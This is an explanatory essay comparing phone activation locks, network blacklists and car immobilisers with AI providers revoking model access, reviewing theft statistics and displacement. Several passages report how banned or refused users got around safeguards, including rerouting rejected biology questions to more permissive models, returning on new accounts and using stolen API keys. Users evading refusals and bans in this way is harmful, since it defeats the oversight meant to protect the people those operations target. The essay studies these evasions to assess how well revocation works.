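# What device kill switches teach about revoking access to AI models

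## What is a remote kill switch, and what is its counterpart for an AI model?

A remote kill switch disables a device from a distance, so that a thief cannot use it or sell it as a working machine. The term is mostly used for smartphones. In 2014 California passed a law that required manufacturers to build a kill switch into new phones and turn it on by default, as Kopytoff reported in *Smartphone thieves, meet California's kill switch* (2014). Apple, Google, Samsung and the large carriers had opposed legislation, arguing among other things that hackers might exploit the feature. The counterpart for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is revocation, in which a provider withdraws access it had given to a key, an account, an organisation or a country. Companies that run AI models on their own servers can do this by refusing to serve the user.

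In 2024 a thief in London stole Alex Pikula's phone, which was later taken to Shenzhen, China. It was still linked to his Apple ID, the account that ties an iPhone to its owner. Gangs cannot reset a phone for a new buyer while that link remains, according to The Star's *Their phones were stolen in London. Then the threats started* (2026). In October 2025 a user asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement.

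In both cases, the people who were blocked kept going. Pikula had set the lost phone to display his mother's number, and she began to receive messages from people who wanted her to unlink it: a fake notice from Apple Pay, then a chatty note from a supposed buyer, then a video of a man with a gun and threats of rape and murder. Pikula doubted the threats but gave in, and the messages stopped. The ChatGPT user came back at the end of October to have a status report polished. It described the campaign against Takaichi as already under way, so the operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other papers from the same user mentioned Chinese AI models that the operators ran on their own machines. OpenAI banned the account.

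In the second case, the campaign got around a refusal before the user was banned, so the episode is not evidence of what a user does after losing an account. The campaign also achieved little. The videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views and the most popular meme had 108, although the user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

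### Three ways to disable a device

An activation lock stops anyone from setting up a wiped phone without the owner's account. Owners turn it on before any theft happens, often without noticing. Apple's version, for example, comes on automatically with Find My, the company's service for locating lost devices. Apple (2025) describes it as tying the phone to the original owner's account until someone enters that account's password. The phone checks with Apple's servers each time someone activates it. Apple notes that erasing the phone remotely does not remove the lock, so an owner can destroy the data and still prevent anyone else from setting up the phone.

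The lock disables fairly little of the phone. The screen, battery and cameras still work, and a workshop can remove them. Emmeline Taylor, a criminologist at City St George's, University of London, described a phone bound to someone else's Apple ID as good only for spare parts. BBC's *Thieves snatched his phone in London* follows another stolen iPhone to Shenzhen, where workshops dismantle the phones they cannot unlock.

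A blacklist blocks a phone from mobile networks without changing the phone itself. Every phone has an IMEI, a serial number that identifies it to mobile networks. Once a customer reports a theft, the operator can refuse service to that number and add it to a shared list so that operators abroad can refuse it too. GSMA's *Mobile devices*, a policy page from the mobile operators' trade association, acknowledges that this kind of blocking does nothing over Wi-Fi. Blocking also depends on each network taking part and on how quickly it happens. Mat Evans, a police officer who has led a team on phone theft in the West Midlands, told the BBC that thieves pass phones to known buyers of stolen goods within a couple of hours. A block after that matters little to the thief, who has already been paid.

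An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without the right coded key. A chip in the key carries the code, and the car's electronics check it. The check is automatic, so nobody needs to know that a theft is in progress. Strictly speaking, an immobiliser is not a remote kill switch, but it belongs in the comparison because it is the best-studied case of disablement and the simplest example of a machine that works only for the right person.

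### What an AI provider can switch off

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's servers, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. People reach it through a website, an app, or an API, which is an interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another. An account is the provider's record of a customer, with a login and a history of use. An API key is a secret string that lets software use the model, with the use charged to an account. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Examples include DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that were among those the banned ChatGPT user mentioned.

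Providers can revoke access only to models they host. The user's computer sends text to the provider and receives text back, while the model stays on the provider's machines. If the provider refuses the request, the user has nothing left to run. With an open-weight model, users have the files and can run them on their own or rented hardware. The developer can take down the download page but can't disable copies that users have already downloaded.

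A hosted model is easier to disable than a phone because it depends on the provider for every answer, so the provider can cut a user off in the middle of a task. An iPhone has to contact Apple at activation, but its owner can then use it for months before it has to do so again.

But a provider that revokes access cuts off only future help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile operators. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work, but the platform kept running on the client's premises with local AI models.

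The person using an account may also not be its owner. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks for a month, using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. To the provider, the traffic appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. This case closely resembles phone theft, since the thief holds someone else's property and the provider can make it worthless by cancelling the key. An ordinary ban instead takes a tool away from a customer whom the provider admitted and who was using it to harm somebody else. Locking a stolen phone reduces the motive for stealing it, but banning a scammer makes one way of scamming less convenient without making scamming less profitable.

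### Deterrence and incapacitation

Deterrence means that the offender expects to gain too little and does not try. Incapacitation means that the offender tries and fails, because the block holds. (Criminologists often use the second word for prison, which keeps an offender off the street; here it covers any block that defeats an attempt.)

The difference between deterring theft and preventing it is clearest with phones. An activation lock matters only once the owner has lost the phone. It makes the phone hard to resell, but the victim still has to buy a new one. The lock therefore protects people almost entirely through deterrence, and Apple describes it as a feature meant to discourage criminals from stealing devices. An immobiliser can protect the owner even against a thief who has never heard of it, because it stops the thief from driving the car away.

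Deterrence runs on what thieves believe. A thief on an e-bike cannot see whether a particular phone carries a lock, so the thing to consider is the average phone. Suppose that a share p of phones carry a working lock, that an unlocked phone sells for V, and that a locked one brings S for its parts. The expected takings from one snatch are then

(1 − p) × V + p × S.

If a usable phone sells for £400 and a locked one brings £100 for parts (both prices are invented), a stolen phone is worth £400 on average when no phones have locks, £250 when half do, and £130 when nine in ten do. This is the reasoning behind California's requirement that the lock be on by default. Kopytoff wrote that supporters of the law believed thieves would stop only once they were convinced that stolen phones had no value. An optional lock that few people turn on would not convince them of that.

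The same sum shows the limit of deterrence, because the takings never fall below S however many phones carry locks. Threats raise the takings again, because a £100 phone becomes worth £400 when the victim gives in. Toby Davies, an expert on crime analysis at the University of Leeds, told The New York Times, in an article The Star reprinted, that sending the texts would be worth the effort even if only a small proportion of victims complied.

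For AI accounts, incapacitation is much easier to observe than deterrence. A ban stops a particular user at a particular moment, so the provider can count it, but no one has a record of the people who never open an account because they expect to lose it. The companies' published cases therefore come only from people who were not deterred, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so persistent offenders are probably over-represented.

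Deterrence may be weak here, however. A phone thief risks arrest with every theft, but a user who loses an AI account may lose very little. One Iranian actor in Anthropic's report, for example, developed malware on free accounts. If a ban sets a user back only a few minutes, the threat of one will not deter anyone with a serious purpose.

### Where the blocked harm goes

Some offenders give up when a block stops them. Others find another way, and three terms cover the main possibilities.

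*Displacement* is the shift of an offence to another target, method, place or type of crime. For example, a burglar sees a new alarm on one house and breaks into the house next door.

*Re-entry* means returning to the same service after a ban by using a new account or someone else's. For example, a man barred from a library for keeping its books might continue borrowing with his sister's card.

*Substitution* means switching to another product that serves the same purpose. A banned AI user can turn to another company's model or an open-weight one, just as a borrower barred from one library can join the library in the next town.

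Substitution, where a criminal switches to another model, is often a form of displacement because changing models also changes the criminal's method. It deserves its own name because the remedy differs. A provider can work against re-entry on its own by recognising people it has banned, but it can do little alone about substitution, which depends on what other companies allow and which models are already free to download.

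A banned operator can both regain access and switch to other models. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries the company does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform in May 2026. The operator was back within days, and then changed the platform to send biology questions that Claude would reject to more permissive models. But people do not always switch when they can. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American technology although Chinese models were available. OpenAI could not determine why they used ChatGPT instead.

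For phones, cars and AI accounts, the question is how much of the blocked harm disappears and how much of it moves. If a measure blocks B offences and M of them reappear in another form, the share that moved is M divided by B. Counting those offences is the hard part. Kopytoff reported that during the first six months of Apple's lock, iPhone thefts in San Francisco fell by 38%, while thefts of Samsung phones, which had no similar lock, rose by 12%. Suppose the city had started with 1,000 iPhone thefts and 500 Samsung thefts. There would then have been 380 fewer iPhone thefts and 60 more Samsung thefts, so 16% would have moved. If it had started with 500 iPhone thefts and 1,000 Samsung thefts, the changes would have been 190 and 120, and the share would have been 63%. Both shares are upper limits, because they count every extra Samsung theft as a displaced iPhone theft.

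Offences can also become less or more serious when a block pushes offenders to another method. A thief earns less from a dismantled phone than from a working one, and a banned user who switches to a weaker model gets weaker help. But nobody would have threatened Pikula's mother if her son's phone had not had a lock.

An AI provider's count of banned users who return is a minimum, because it leaves out those who come back unnoticed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had banned a user in June 2025 and had a system for spotting repeat offenders. That user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, as WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports. OpenAI found the user's second account only after the killer's name became public.

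## Did engine immobilisers reduce car theft?

Immobilisers greatly reduced car theft. The best estimate comes from the Netherlands, where they cut a car's risk of theft by about 40%. Thieves offset some of this reduction by stealing older cars instead, and a few began stealing keys, but neither came close to cancelling it once most cars on the road had immobilisers.

### The European mandate

In November 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that required an electronic immobiliser in every new passenger car from October 1998. Car theft had risen sharply in the early 1990s, and many thieves hot-wired cars, which an immobiliser prevents. Manufacturers began fitting the device before the deadline, and the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

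The effect of a security device is usually hard to measure because people who buy one differ from people who don't. Some owners may buy one because theft is common on their street, which can make the device look useless. Others may buy one because they are careful, and some of the benefit of their other precautions, such as parking under a street lamp, is then attributed to the device. The mandate removed most of this problem because whether a car had an immobiliser depended on when it was built, not on its risk of theft. Economists call this a natural experiment, since the devices were distributed much as a researcher might have distributed them.

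*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used the Dutch vehicle authority's records of every car stolen from 1995 to 2008. It covered 24 models, from the Renault Twingo to the Mercedes E-class, that were on sale both before and after immobilisers became standard. It left out models that were redesigned at the same time, such as the Peugeot 205, which was replaced by the 206, because any change in thefts could have come from either the immobiliser or the new design. Grouping the cars by model, age and calendar year gave 3,597 theft rates, such as the share of five-year-old Volkswagen Golfs stolen in 2001.

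### What happened to Dutch cars

The main equation has this form:

ln(theft rate) = β × immobiliser + calendar year + age + model + year of manufacture + error

The immobiliser variable is the share of the cars in question that had the device as standard, and β is its effect. The other terms are fixed effects, which are separate constants for each year, age and model. The constant for 2001 absorbs whatever pushed all car theft up or down that year, such as a police campaign, and the constant for the Golf absorbs its lasting popularity with thieves. β is therefore estimated from differences in when models got the device. For example, a 1996 Golf had it but a 1996 Renault Clio did not.

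Van Ours and Vollaard estimate β at −0.72 and report this as a 72% reduction. But the equation uses logarithms, so a coefficient b multiplies the theft rate by e^b, and reading b directly as a percentage is accurate only when b is small. Here e^−0.72 is 0.49, so the theft rate was 51% lower. The raw figures agree, with thieves taking 3.9 of every 1,000 cars without the device each year and 1.9 of every 1,000 with it.

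Even 51% overstates the device's effect, because it compares protected cars with unprotected ones that thieves may have been stealing instead. Van Ours and Vollaard therefore added a variable for unprotected cars in the years after protected versions had come on the market. Its coefficient is +0.26, which means these older cars became about 30% more likely to be stolen. With that variable included, the coefficient for protected cars shrinks to −0.46, a 37% reduction in theft. The estimate for the older cars is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.13, so the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to about two-thirds.

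Thieves could tell which cars were likely to lack an immobiliser. The device is invisible from the pavement, but Dutch number plates show roughly when a car was registered, and a model that had gone out of production before 1998 was an obvious target. The researchers also checked whether thieves had switched to motorcycles, and found that motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995.

The 2013 working paper version of the study gives a reduction of about 50%, while *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the version published in the *Economic Journal*, gives 40%. The conversion from logarithms probably explains most of the difference. The working paper treated a logarithmic estimate of −0.46 as a percentage and rounded it up to 50%, but the correct conversion is 37%, which is close to the later figure.

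Immobilisers added at most €50 to the cost of a car, so they were worth fitting under any of the estimates of how much they reduced theft. Before immobilisers, thieves took about 0.5% of Dutch cars a year, and a car lasted about 14.5 years, so each car had a lifetime theft risk of about 7.25%. If immobilisers cut that risk by 46%, fitting them to 30 cars averts one theft, at a cost of €1,500. At 40%, it takes 34 cars and €1,700, and at 37%, 37 cars and nearly €1,900. Van Ours and Vollaard collected estimates of what a vehicle theft costs society, which range from €5,000 to €12,000.

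### Why the gains came late

England and Wales had a much larger fall in theft. Immobilisers explain only part of it, and something else must have started it. Police recorded 597,519 vehicle thefts in 1993 and 75,330 in 2013. In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a review for Britain's Home Office, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) point out that only about one vehicle in twenty had an immobiliser in 1993, and that thieves preferred older cars. Between 1996 and 1997, theft rates fell by 17% for cars built in the 1990s and by 16% for cars built earlier, nearly all of which lacked the device. Burglary was also falling at the time.

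The review estimated the immobiliser's share of the fall in vehicle theft in two ways. One model follows the spread of immobilisers through the country's vehicles and applies the Dutch result to each protected vehicle. It attributes 43% of the fall between 1992 and 2013, or about four million thefts, to immobilisers. The other model uses the trend in burglary to estimate how vehicle theft would have changed without immobilisers, and it attributes 23% to them. The review therefore concludes that immobilisers account for at least a quarter of the fall and possibly as much as half. The upper end should be a little lower, because the first model treats the Dutch estimate of −0.46 as a 46% reduction, when it corresponds to about 37%. Correcting this lowers the 43% to about 35%.

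The timing of the fall in theft is better evidence than either model. Immobilisers appeared at about the same time in all seven countries that Morgan and colleagues studied, but they spread at different speeds. In each country, theft fell steeply around the time that half of all vehicles had one.

| Country | Mandate for new cars | Half of vehicles protected (estimate) | Vehicle theft, five years before | Vehicle theft, five years after | Burglary, five years after |
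|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1998 | 2000 | −33% | −41% | −29% |
| Scotland | 1998 | 2000 | −31% | −35% | −33% |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2000 | −5% | −44% | +5% |
| Sweden | 1998 | 2000 | +9% | −39% | −16% |
| Australia | 2001 | 2000 | +9% | −46% | −40% |
| United States | none | 2006 | −2% | −34% | −4% |
| Canada | 2007 | 2006 | −6% | −46% | −24% |

The burglary column is a check for a general fall in crime, which should have reduced burglary too. In Scotland and Australia, burglary fell nearly as much as vehicle theft, so those two countries are weak evidence for immobilisers. In the Netherlands and the United States, burglary barely changed while vehicle theft dropped by a third or more, which a general decline in crime cannot explain. The American date is uncertain, though. Van Ours and Vollaard thought only about a third of American cars had an immobiliser by 2010.

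The Dutch coefficients suggest why the halfway point should matter. In a country with 1,000 car thefts a year and no immobilisers, thefts would fall to about 630 if every car were given the device. If only half were, thieves would take 315 protected cars and 650 unprotected ones, because each unprotected car would become 30% more likely to be stolen. The total would be 965. The 37% is therefore best read as the gain from protecting every car, although the working paper presents its figure as the average for 1995 to 2008. The estimate for older cars is too uncertain to make 965 a forecast, but the example shows how displacement can cancel most of the benefit while many cars are still unprotected.

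British records show the same shift. In 1997 thieves took about 2% of the cars registered in 1990. In 2003 they took more than 3% of those still on the road, although car theft overall had fallen since 1997. In Australia, total thefts kept rising until 2001.

Governments could have reduced theft sooner by requiring immobilisers in old cars as well as new ones. West Germany did this with steering locks in 1961, and thefts fell by 20% in three years. Britain and the United States required steering locks only in new cars, and the effect there was weaker and slower.

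### Opportunists and professionals

Some people steal a car to get home after a night out or for the fun of driving it, then abandon it. Others steal to order, and the car goes abroad or to a workshop that sells the parts. Researchers usually tell the two apart by whether the police recover the car. This test is rough, since a joyrider may burn the car and a professional may strip it and dump the shell.

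Van Ours and Vollaard used car prices to examine how immobilisers affected opportunistic theft, assuming that opportunists take cheap cars parked in the street. They estimated the effect separately for five segments of the market, allowing for the shift in theft to older cars.

| Segment | Example | Coefficient | Change in theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| City car | Renault Twingo | −0.68 | −49% |
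| Economy | Opel Corsa | −0.75 | −53% |
| Compact | Volkswagen Golf | −0.34 | −29% |
| Mid-size | BMW 3-series | −0.31 | −27% |
| Executive | Mercedes E-class | −0.16 | −15%, not statistically significant |

Immobilisers cut thefts of city cars, the cheapest type, by 49%. For executive cars, the most expensive, the estimated cut was 15%, but immobilisers may have had no effect. This fits the idea that an immobiliser stops an opportunist more easily than an organised gang. However, the sample includes only two executive models, and buyers of expensive cars were more likely to have an immobiliser already as an optional extra, which would make the mandate look less effective for those cars. Thieves also took executive cars about four times as often as city cars, so a 15% cut, if real, prevented about as many thefts per executive car as the 49% cut did per city car.

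*Engine Immobilisers* (Potter and Thomas, 2001) compared theft rates in Australia using police and registration records for 2000. Outside Western Australia, thieves took 140 of every 10,000 vehicles without an immobiliser and 29 of every 10,000 with one that met the national standard. Much of that gap arose because the vehicles without immobilisers were older. Among vehicles built after 1991, the rates were 48 and 29, a difference of 39%. Vehicles whose immobilisers did not meet the standard were stolen no less often than vehicles with none, at 53 per 10,000.

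CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of crime-prevention programmes, rates immobilisers "Effective" based on this study. But it notes that Potter and Thomas did not check whether thefts were already falling before immobilisers were introduced or whether thieves moved to unprotected cars.

Western Australia went further than any European country. From 1997 the state paid owners $30 towards an immobiliser, and from July 1999 it required one in every new passenger car and in most used cars when they changed hands. Potter and Thomas found that thefts there fell from April 1998 while every other state reported an increase. In 2000 thieves took 74 of every 10,000 old vehicles that had an immobiliser because of the new law, compared with 110 of every 10,000 vehicles of similar age without one. Fitting an immobiliser to an older car therefore helped, but cars with factory-fitted ones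 did much better, at 29 per 10,000.

The share of stolen vehicles that the police recovered fell over the same period, from 92% in 1997–98 to 77% in early 2001. Potter and Thomas infer that opportunists were dropping out while professionals carried on. But the unrecovered share nearly tripled, from 8% to 23%, so unless total thefts had fallen by almost two-thirds, more vehicles were going unrecovered than before the scheme.

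The evidence is mixed. Morgan and colleagues note that a later version of the Dutch study found immobilisers very effective against both thefts in which the car was never recovered and those in which it was. Some professional thieves evidently gave up too, or at least stole fewer cars.

### How the protection aged

Thieves have a strong reason to learn to defeat immobilisers, since every new car has one. But according to van Ours and Vollaard, an immobiliser that met the European rules was at first nearly impossible to defeat, so thieves had to get the key or haul the car away. They took about ten years to find an electronic way around it, which required preparation and technical skill. In the Dutch theft figures, cars built up to ten years after immobilisers became mandatory were about as safe from theft as those built soon after.

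The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of households about crimes against them, found that thieves used a key in 9% of vehicle thefts in 1995 and 46% in 2013–14. The share involving forced locks fell from 65% to 18%. Total thefts collapsed over the same period, so the larger share for keys is not evidence of large-scale displacement. Applying the percentages to police counts gives about 46,000 thefts with a key in 1995 and 35,000 in 2013. Key theft became the typical method mostly because other methods had stopped working.

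Those two numbers are rough. The last survey figure rests on 43 thefts, and the police record a car theft as a burglary if the keys were taken from a burgled house, so the true number for 2013 was probably higher. Some thieves certainly did switch to stealing keys. Morgan and colleagues cite police data from Northumbria and Greater Manchester in which 85% of the stolen cars registered after 1997 were taken using their keys, most often after a burglary. This is worse for the victim, because a thief who would once have taken the car from the street now enters the house for the keys or robs the driver.

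Some thieves may have switched to motorcycles. Between 2012 and 2014, car thefts in London fell by about 2,800 (15%), while motorcycle thefts rose by about 2,900 (44%). The review found no direct evidence that the same people were responsible, but immobilisers do little to protect motorcycles, which two people can lift into a van.

By 2016 tools for defeating immobilisers electronically were on open sale, but few thieves seemed to use them. The risk of arrest was not the reason, since police closed 86% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales in 2014–15 without identifying a suspect. Morgan and colleagues suggested that there may have been fewer would-be thieves by then, or that cameras or the need to buy equipment in advance may have discouraged people who steal on impulse. They worried most that word of the tools had not spread yet.

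### Hyundai and Kia

A few years later, word did spread in the United States about how to steal cars that had no immobiliser. No American law required immobilisers, but most manufacturers fitted them anyway. By 2015 they were standard on 96% of those manufacturers' model lines, compared with only 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's. Theft claims for the two brands still stayed close to the national average until 2020. Then videos showing how to steal the cars spread on social media. Although the cars had not changed, theft claims for Hyundais and Kias in Wisconsin were over 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019, according to an estimate by the Highway Loss Data Institute (2021), a non-profit that analyses insurance claims.

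In February 2023 the companies began offering owners a free software upgrade that stops the car from starting unless a key is in the ignition. It comes with a window sticker to warn thieves. It is not quite an immobiliser, because it works only if the driver locks the doors with the remote control on the key. Morgan and colleagues had observed that the devices with the best record require no action from the owner, but with this upgrade the owner has to visit a dealer once and use the remote every time they lock the car.

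The upgrade still helped. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compares upgraded cars with eligible cars that had not been upgraded, during 2023 and 2024. It adjusts for differences in model, state, population density, and the driver's age and marital status. Upgraded cars had 46% fewer theft claims, including claims for stolen parts and belongings, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car.

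This evidence is weaker than the Dutch study's because owners chose whether to get the upgrade. Those who did may also have parked more carefully, which would make the 46% too high. Or they may have been at greater risk of theft, which would make it too low.

Upgraded cars also had 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in before discovering that they could not start the car, then left it damaged. In these cases the upgrade prevented the theft, but the sticker did not deter the break-in, and the owner still got a repair bill.

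A year before the 46% estimate, *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, put the reduction at more than half. The gap narrowed because thieves were also losing interest in cars without the upgrade, which is good news. In the Netherlands, by contrast, unprotected cars had become more attractive to thieves as protection spread.

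The upgrade itself can explain only part of this decline. By December 2024, theft claims for eligible Hyundais had fallen by 71% from their mid-2023 peak, and about 41% of those cars had received the upgrade. If it cut theft by 46% for each upgraded car, total claims should have fallen by about 19%. Even in the places with the highest uptake, 73%, the expected fall is only 34%. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that publicity about the upgrade also deterred thieves from targeting cars without it. The fashion for these thefts among teenagers may also have passed, and no one has separated the two effects.

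Thieves don't seem to have moved to other makes either. Americans reported nearly 660,000 stolen vehicles in 2025, the fewest in decades, according to F&I and Showroom's *Fewer Cars Disappeared Last Year* (2026), which cites the National Insurance Crime Bureau. The Truth About Cars' *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen* reports, also from the bureau's figures, that Hyundai and Kia made up 21% of thefts in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. These figures imply that thefts of the two brands fell by about a third in 2025, from roughly 137,000 to 92,000, while thefts of all other makes fell by about a fifth. Some Kia thieves may have switched to other cars, but if so, a larger drop in other thefts of those cars hid the effect.

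The remaining thefts may be professional. Verisk, which supplies data to insurers, reports in *Lower claims volume in 2025 masks shifting risks* that American car theft claims fell by 25% in 2025, while the remaining thefts became more concentrated on particular models. Some of these were still Hyundais and Kias, but others were Infinitis and Acuras, more expensive cars whose appeal to thieves doesn't depend on viral videos.

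## Did activation locks reduce smartphone theft?

Activation locks probably reduced smartphone theft in the years after Apple introduced its lock in 2013, but nobody has measured the effect well. iPhone thefts fell in most of the cities that published figures. Campaigners for kill switches announced falls of 19% to 40% and credited the lock. In the most careful analysis, of thefts in London, the fall attributed to the lock was much smaller, between 2% and 11% over the first few months.

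### From opt-in to default

Apple added its activation lock to the iPhone in September 2013 with the iOS 7 software update. Owners had to turn it on at first, but a year later, iOS 8 made it on by default (Weiss, 2015, *California's Smartphone Kill-Switch Law Now in Effect*).

The effect of the new default depends on how many owners had already turned the lock on. The Georgia Straight's *Homeless in Vancouver* repeats reports from December 2013 that about four in five iPhone users in San Francisco had done so. If that is right, the default could add protection for only the remaining fifth. But the figure is second-hand, and owners elsewhere were probably less aware of the lock, since San Francisco's district attorney was campaigning for kill switches at the time.

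Other phones took longer to get activation locks. Samsung put a similar lock on a few models in 2013, according to Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015). Many people expected version 5.0 of Android, Google's phone software, to bring one to most other phones in late 2014, but manufacturers did not implement the lock. Android owners were still waiting in June 2015, and most who wanted protection had to download a security app.

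### What Minnesota and California required

Minnesota passed the first American kill switch law in May 2014. The Minnesota Legislature's *S.F. No. 1740* required new smartphones made from July 2015 onward to have an anti-theft function or "be capable of downloading that functionality", at no cost to the buyer. The law did not define the function or require anyone to turn it on. MPR News' *Will the "kill switch" cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) observed that the text does not require a kill switch. Almost any phone that can install an app would seem to comply. The wording was the same in *Minnesota Statutes 325F.698* (2025).

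The other half of Minnesota's law was stricter and regulated dealers who buy used phones. From July 2014 they had to record each seller's identity document, film the seller's face, refuse sellers under 18 and pay by mailed cheque or electronic transfer. These rules make a stolen phone harder to sell whether or not it has a lock. But online marketplaces did not have to keep the records, and the rules exempted the trade-in programmes of carriers and manufacturers.

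The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014), signed into law that August, was much more specific about the phone. The lock must be able to disable calls, texts, browsing and apps for anyone but an authorised user. It must survive a factory reset, and the owner must be able to reverse it. Emergency calls must still work. A shop that knowingly sells a phone without such a lock risks a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

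The California law requires a phone to prompt its owner to turn the lock on during setup, and the owner may decline. An earlier draft would have required the lock to "be enabled by default", and news reports usually describe the final law that way. Apple went further with iOS 8 than California later required, by turning the lock on by default.

| | What the buyer gets | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|---|
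| Minnesota law | A free anti-theft function, possibly as a download | Find it and turn it on |
| California law | A lock built into the phone | Accept a prompt during setup |
| Apple from iOS 8 | A lock that is already on | Nothing |

California's legislators wanted the lock on nearly every phone because thieves cannot tell which phones have it enabled.

The requirements for new phones took effect in both states in July 2015, so they cannot have directly caused any earlier fall in thefts. But the laws may have led manufacturers to add kill switches sooner. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, reports a reader's observation that Google and Microsoft promised kill switches only after Minnesota had acted.

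### The campaigners' figures

Most of the early statistics came from Secure Our Smartphones, a campaign for kill switches that began in June 2013. Its co-chairs were Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, and Boris Johnson, then mayor of London. All three had argued for laws requiring kill switches. The police supplied the counts, but the campaign chose which periods and phones to compare.

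It published its first results in June 2014, and Claims Journal (2014) reported them. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| City | Periods compared | Apple | Samsung | Apple relative to Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (robberies) | January–May 2014 with January–May 2013 | −19% | over +40% | at least −42% |
| San Francisco (robberies) | Six months after the lock with six months before | −38% | +12% | −45% |
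| London (thefts) | Six months after the lock with six months before | −24% | +3% | −26% |

(The New York figure for Samsung includes grand larcenies, meaning serious thefts without force. Grand larcenies of Apple products fell by 29%.)

The calculation uses Samsung phones as a rough control group, assuming that without Apple's lock, iPhone thefts would have changed as Samsung thefts did. In San Francisco, robberies of Samsung phones rose to 112% of their earlier level while robberies of iPhones fell to 62%, which is 45% lower than the Samsung figure.

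That assumption is doubtful, and the estimated effect depends heavily on it. The Georgia Straight, citing PC World, reports that theft in general fell by 10% in New York during the same five months. Using all theft instead of Samsung phone theft as the control group reduces the lock's apparent effect there from 42% to 10%.

Samsung phones make a poor control group partly because the iPhone lock may have affected them too. If thieves gave up on iPhones and took Samsungs instead, the lock caused the rise in Samsung thefts, and counting that rise as the background trend exaggerates the benefit. The Dutch study of immobilisers had the same problem with older cars. Samsung thefts may also have risen because more people owned Samsung phones. Smartphone ownership was growing fast, and the campaign counted thefts, not thefts per phone in use. Some Samsung phones already had a lock, including the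 Galaxy S5 from April 2014, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

Seasonal changes in theft could also distort the San Francisco and London figures, which compare roughly the spring and summer of 2013 with the following autumn and winter. Street theft may vary with the weather and the number of people outdoors. The New York figures avoid this problem because they compare the same months in two years. The Samsung comparison helps with the other two cities because a seasonal change would affect both brands.

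Elmer-DeWitt objected in Fortune that the campaign had published percentages without the underlying numbers, so readers could not compare a 12% rise in Samsung thefts with a 38% fall in iPhone thefts. Weiss cites a report that fills part of this gap, by an advisory panel to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. It found that 59% of San Francisco's roughly 4,000 robberies in 2013 involved a smartphone, and that 69% of the smartphones stolen in robberies were Apple's. That is about 2,360 smartphone robberies in the year, or 1,180 in six months, of which about 810 involved iPhones and at most 370 involved Samsungs.

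A 38% fall would then mean about 310 fewer iPhone robberies, and a 12% rise would mean at most 44 more Samsung robberies. So a switch to Samsung phones can have offset at most about one-seventh of the fall in iPhone robberies. The estimate is rough, because the 2013 totals include a few months in which the lock already existed. It also leaves out robbers who switched to other brands or to stealing other things.

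In the campaign's second set of figures, from February 2015, smartphone robberies in San Francisco fell by 27% overall and iPhone robberies by 40%, according to The Register's *Now not even muggers want your iPhone* (2015). If iPhones made up 69% of smartphone robberies at the start, their fall accounts for the whole drop, and robberies of other phones hardly changed. This suggests the lock worked, since a large shift to other brands would have raised robberies of other phones and a general collapse in phone robbery would have lowered them. However, the figures would look the same if a general decline had been offset by some thieves switching to other brands.

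The second set of figures is harder to interpret because news outlets gave different dates for it. The Register dates the San Francisco and New York figures from January 2013 to December 2014, while Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015) gives the same iPhone percentages for the 12 months after September 2013. PYMNTS notes that the figures mostly cover the period before Apple turned the lock on by default, so they are evidence about an opt-in lock.

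The reported halving of phone theft in London probably covers only some thefts, such as phones taken directly from people. AFP's *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015) reported that the monthly number of stolen phones had halved since September 2013, or 20,000 fewer victims a year. Londoners reported almost 100,000 phones stolen in 2013, so a drop of 20,000 would be about a fifth.

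### What thefts in London showed

Shortly before that, the Home Office had published a more detailed study of London, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014). It analysed crime reports from August 2012 to early January 2014. The team, a company that began as a British government unit, wanted to tell consumers which phones thieves preferred. Over half of the stolen phones were iPhones, but that alone did not show a preference, because even thieves who take whatever they find will often steal a popular phone.

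What the team needed was the number of phones of each model in use. The mobile operators had this information and refused to share it, according to the Behavioural Insights Team. So the team estimated it from the thefts themselves. A thief who snatches a phone from someone's hand can see what it is, but a thief who steals a closed handbag cannot. The phones in stolen bags should therefore be close to a random sample of the phones people carry. This led to a measure called the Mobile Phone Theft Ratio:

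theft ratio = model's share of targeted thefts ÷ model's share of untargeted thefts

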